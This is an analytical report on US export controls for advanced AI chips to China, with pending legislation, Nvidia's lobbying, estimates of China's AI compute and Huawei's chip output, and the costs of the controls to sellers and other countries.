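### The Chip Security Act

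The June text of this bill is a separate document, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who had drafted a similar amendment to the 2025 defence bill, offered it. The June text would require advanced data-centre chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them.

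The term covers more than location checks. A timed signal to a trusted server would count, but so would regular on-site audits or inventories, or regular statements by a reliable company that every chip is accounted for. The Commerce Secretary could also vary the requirement by region and by company, so a data centre in Johor might face signal checks while one in Osaka only filed reports. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might qualify as inventory monitoring, depending on how strictly the secretary read "reliable", since an operator can leave servers out of it.

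If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the timetable would run as follows:

- By 29 July 2027 the secretary reports to Congress on which mechanisms would work and what they would cost.
- By 27 September the department publishes draft regulations for comment.
- By 31 December 2027 the final rule is out and the requirement applies.

For comparison, BIS issued its November rule on rented computing without waiting for comments. The requirement would also apply only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the rule takes effect, so it would not cover a smuggled H100 already in Shenzhen.

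Industry won several protections in the bill. It does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, anything else that hinders how a chip works, or location checks that need hardware changes. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chips. The secretary can waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only after finding, among other things, that competing foreign chips are available in volume and that existing powers have not dealt with the problem.

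The secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone who designs, sells or distributes the chips to provide this information. This may be the most useful part of the bill, since inspectors currently have no central list to check a site against. Breaking any of these requirements would violate the 2018 Act. The bill requires the secretary to report any recommendations for loosening the rules, but it doesn't promise easier licences to data centres that accept the checks.

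### Rented computing, and American buyers first

The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but not the Senate. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). BIS's rule covers rentals through the hardware, and is weakest when applied to chips that operators installed years ago. The bill would let the department require a licence for the rental itself.

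The bill would ban nothing on its own, so an administration could let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia by not using the power it grants. Nvidia supports giving the remote access rule a basis in statute, according to Business Standard. The company has little to lose by doing so while BIS already enforces the rule.

The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored in 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would require the United States to negotiate with allies and then impose its own controls on foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML.

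### What the 2025 lobbying achieved

Nvidia led the campaign against the GAIN AI Act, with the White House's support. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang had just agreed that the best chips should go to American companies, and he said he did not remember calling the bill detrimental to the United States.

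Within weeks of the bill's defeat, the administration cleared the H200 for export to China. Banks says that BIS put the core of his bill into its January 2026 rule, and the rule does require sellers to certify that a sale to China delays no American order. But BIS interprets that condition, and it approved hundreds of thousands of chips during a severe shortage. The lobbying therefore replaced a duty that Congress would have set with one that the administration could apply as loosely as it liked. If Banks's figure is right, Nvidia's $5 million was about 0.2% of its licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

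In January 2026 about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, in very similar words, and two of the posts contained the same typing error. Some of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm known for undisclosed paid campaigns. Khawam notes that no one has established who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, called for a defence bill without the provisions, to protect the chip industry. These efforts had much less effect after the scandal over Huang. Eastland reports that the three bills came through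 negotiations with "minimal changes". The main concession was to toolmakers, who would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

### The arguments

Supporters want Congress to have a say over sales they regard as close to arms deals. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that the review process has existed since 1976 and argues that American firms should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries. Some AI developers agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

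David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. He also endorsed a post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on presidential authority. That objection is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control chip exports because Congress has let them, through four major statutes since 1949. His policy argument is more serious, and Huang repeated a version of it in December when he warned that the limits would give Huawei a protected home market.

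Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as summarised by Mast's committee. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. The department defended the process, saying that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants. That fairly describes ordinary licensing, where the applicant knows its customer best. But these conditions were meant to keep the chips from China's military, and the committees in Congress did not see them until long after the buyers had.

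Khawam, who supports a role for Congress, makes the best argument against a flat ban. He would extend notice and review to the most advanced chips, because a ban can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, while an administration facing review can quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes. His proposal depends on an administration that takes objections seriously, and he concedes that the drafters probably could not count on one. The ban looks safer for the next two years, but review would probably hold up better over ten because chips change every year or two.

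### Where the bills stood on 4 December 2026

| Bill | Earlier progress | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Passed a House committee in January; Banks added a version to the Senate defence bill in July | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Offered as a House amendment in June | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Introduced in both chambers | Cleared for the final defence bill, with softer rules on servicing |
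| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Not one of the three, though the AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own remote access provisions |
| GAIN AI Act | Passed the Senate in 2025 | Dropped in 2025; BIS adopted a similar condition by rule |

Negotiators had not published the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, without the chip provisions. The Senate did not debate its own version, because a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. The two sides have therefore been negotiating a combined text, which both chambers must approve.

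The defence bill is a good vehicle for chip limits because Congress has passed one every year for decades. Trump could veto it, although Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that he would have to sign it because he wants the military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Few bills about chips alone would get such margins. Trump also has less reason to object this time, since he has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips.

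Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The story was published on the day Scott agreed, so his estimate may already be too low. The leaders of both parties had spoken in favour of new limits, and Republicans had a reason to finish quickly because Democrats take over both chambers in January. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

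## What the limits have done to Chinese AI and to the sellers

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and its best models are some months behind the best American ones. It is hard to show how much of either gap the limits caused, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy any chip after 2022. A clean comparison of before and after is not possible either, because the American government tightened or loosened the rules at least six times between October 2023 and November 2026. A Chinese developer that released a model in July 2026 could have used chips obtained under several sets of rules.

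The main rival explanation for the gap in AI computing power is that American companies spend more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Since 2022, American buyers have received about seven times as much new AI computing power as Chinese buyers, so spending alone could account for the whole gap.

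The controls also affect spending, because Alibaba can't spend money on B200s if nobody is allowed to sell them to it. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, lists both export restrictions and tighter finance as pressures on Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, however, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

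### China's share of computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI published probably the best public measure of where AI computing power goes. It combines customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, with an estimate of China's own production. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China got 18% of the chips by number (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so its average chip had a little over half the power of the world's average chip.

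Epoch AI data reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, show that the American share stayed at 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, even though BIS was tightening its rules. It rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, when American companies' spending was rising fast. But Heffernan reports that Chinese companies' investment was growing slightly faster, at more than 80% a year against about 76%. If so, their money was buying less computing power than before, probably partly because of limits on which chips they could buy, including Beijing's own limits.

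Other counts differ, mostly because they include different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures electric power instead of speed. The Institute for Progress tries to include everything, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports a total from an official Chinese body.

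| What was counted | China's figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by speed | Just over 5% of the world's total | Epoch AI |
| China's share by electric power | About 11% | Europe 2031 |
| All computing power available to China in 2026, including smuggled and rented chips | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| AI computing power inside China in September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops | Official body, in 24 часа |

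An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the official total counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. The institute's total, excluding rented chips, is about 3.6 million. Smuggled chips, which owners have good reason not to report, might explain part of the difference. China's share is larger when measured by power than by speed because its chips use more electricity per calculation.

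Buildings and electricity do not seem to be the main constraint on Chinese AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 sites, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. That is more than 40% of American capacity, but China has only about a seventh of America's new AI computing power. The comparison is loose, because most of those data centres also do ordinary computing.

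Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

### How many chips Huawei makes, and how good they are

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic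 per dollar, and the two chips are about equal in memory speed per dollar.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates a wider gap. According to Feith, it expects 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States. At Epoch AI's chip speeds, Huawei's range is equivalent to roughly 200,000 to 550,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 880,000.

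Outsiders have sometimes underestimated Huawei. Kessler estimated that it would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the number at 805,000 and Epoch AI put it at 800,000. Much of that output relied on foreign parts. The Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since said that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews.

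Huawei's bigger problem is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, and an earlier launch doesn't solve it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

| Source of memory for Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips (Epoch AI's median) |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
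| Foreign stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplied to Huawei would raise that share to only about 11%. These forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of Chinese memory production. Still, the evidence that controls hold back Chinese chips is stronger than the evidence for their other effects, because Epoch AI can trace the shortage to high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which China can't freely buy.

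### Rented computing power

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Their share of the computing power that Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models was higher, at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

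This evidence shows that Chinese developers relied on rentals, but it does not yet show that the November rule has cut them off. The rule was about two weeks old in early December, and existing operators have until February to obtain licences. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it strictly.

The six months in ChinaTalk's title are consistent with a rough estimate of how long China would take to replace the lost computing power. The Institute for Progress forecast that China's total would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, which means doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, China would replace a fifth of its total in about five months and a third in about nine. It would probably take longer, because the institute expected rentals to supply over 40% of the growth.

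### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. By Heffernan's account, the institute used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to calculate that a 16-fold advantage would normally give a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes the smaller lead to distillation.

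Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if all four counted equally, each would correspond to about three and a quarter months. Losing a third of its most useful computing power would then put China about two months further behind in models, rather than six.

The claim about distillation is weaker. If the institute estimated the effect by subtracting the actual lag from the expected one, its figure would also include the effect of anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as more efficient training methods. Companies' access rules had not stopped large-scale distillation by the summer of 2026. Any effect of the stricter checks since then would appear mainly in models released in 2027.

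The size of the lag also depends on the test. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. That gap implies that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But when the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 together, they found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. That finding doesn't cover other subjects, where Kimi K3 could be much closer.

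Chinese developers complain of computing shortages. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could put a great deal into research. According to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers after it launched Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity. That is weaker evidence, since a sudden surge in demand can overload any company.

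DeepSeek's experience shows more directly how restricted access to American chips can set a company back. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By April 2026 it had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that it had used them for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cautions that this could mean only the cheaper later stages, not the initial training on trillions of words.

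### Do bans build up Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang's main argument against the controls is that they hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia give Huawei money to expand, and their programmers find and fix faults in its software, which Huawei may need even more than the money. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade but thinks the effect on software is plausible. Chinese developers who are short of chips have a strong incentive to get the most out of Huawei's, and their work could improve its software faster than one would expect from the chips' specifications.

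Some of the figures support him. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. After the US government stopped sales of the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) describes Chinese chips beginning to run popular models and train some. The newsletter AI Central argues that Washington's reversals taught Chinese planners that they could lose access to American chips at any time.

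His critics reply that China would support its own chipmakers anyway, and that a lack of factory capacity holds Huawei back more than a lack of customers. Beijing set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. It set up its third, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, when controls on better chips were well established but Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei.

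Over a year or two, the production figures support the critics. Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, so more demand wouldn't increase its output. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would have provided about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. If Beijing had let them all in, China would have had roughly twice as much new computing power as from Huawei alone. Huawei could probably still have sold everything it made, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered far more H200s than BIS approved.

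Beijing's behaviour also suggests that selling American chips would not stop China from replacing them. When Washington let the H20 and then the H200 back into China, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a plan to run a national network of data centres on 80% Chinese chips by 2028. Chinese factories may not be able to supply enough chips for the plan. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of that site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million, and 80% of that is about 3 million. Huawei would need about three years to make that many at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2028 if the company has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

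Huang could answer that the controls of 2022 and 2023 had already done the damage by convincing Beijing never to rely on Nvidia again. Production figures can't disprove that, and his argument is strongest for software and over the long run. But it leaves out the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which limit Huawei's output whether or not Nvidia sells to China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers are likely to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

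### What the limits cost sellers

Nvidia's clearest loss came from the April 2025 letter that stopped H20 sales to China, because the chip had few other buyers. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and orders it could not cancel, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia sold no H20s in China that quarter and about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. AMD took a charge of about $800 million over the MI308, its chip for China.

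The longer-term loss is harder to estimate. China brought in about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but licensed data-centre sales there made up only about 2% in the quarter to October 2026. At 13%, China would have brought in about $15 billion of that quarter's $115.8 billion revenue, nearly $13 billion more than those licensed sales. Nvidia's actual loss was probably far smaller, because its chips were scarce and it could sell most of them to other buyers.

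Washington also didn't cause all of the loss. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, even though the government had said they could resume, and Nvidia said the large Chinese orders it expected had never arrived. Nvidia lost more than $2 trillion in market value after its peak in October 2026, according to ABC News, but the fall doesn't help separate these effects because the scandal over Huang broke in the same weeks.

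### What the limits cost other countries

Renting chips to Chinese companies was good business for data centres in Southeast Asia, and the November rule puts some of it at risk. If all 1.2 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate earned $1.50 an hour, the price a Chinese university paid for H200s in January, the rent would total nearly $16 billion a year. Operators in the region would lose only part of that even if BIS refused every licence, because some of the chips are elsewhere and other customers could rent many of them while chips are scarce.

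Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must also wait for licences, even if they have no Chinese customers. BIS expects the whole rule to add about a hundred applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, but each could cover thousands of chips. If a Brazilian company had a building ready for 1,000 H200s and waited six months for permission to import them, it would lose about $6.6 million in rental income before running costs, at $1.50 an hour for each chip. BIS has published nothing on how long these licences take, so nobody can yet say whether six months is typical.
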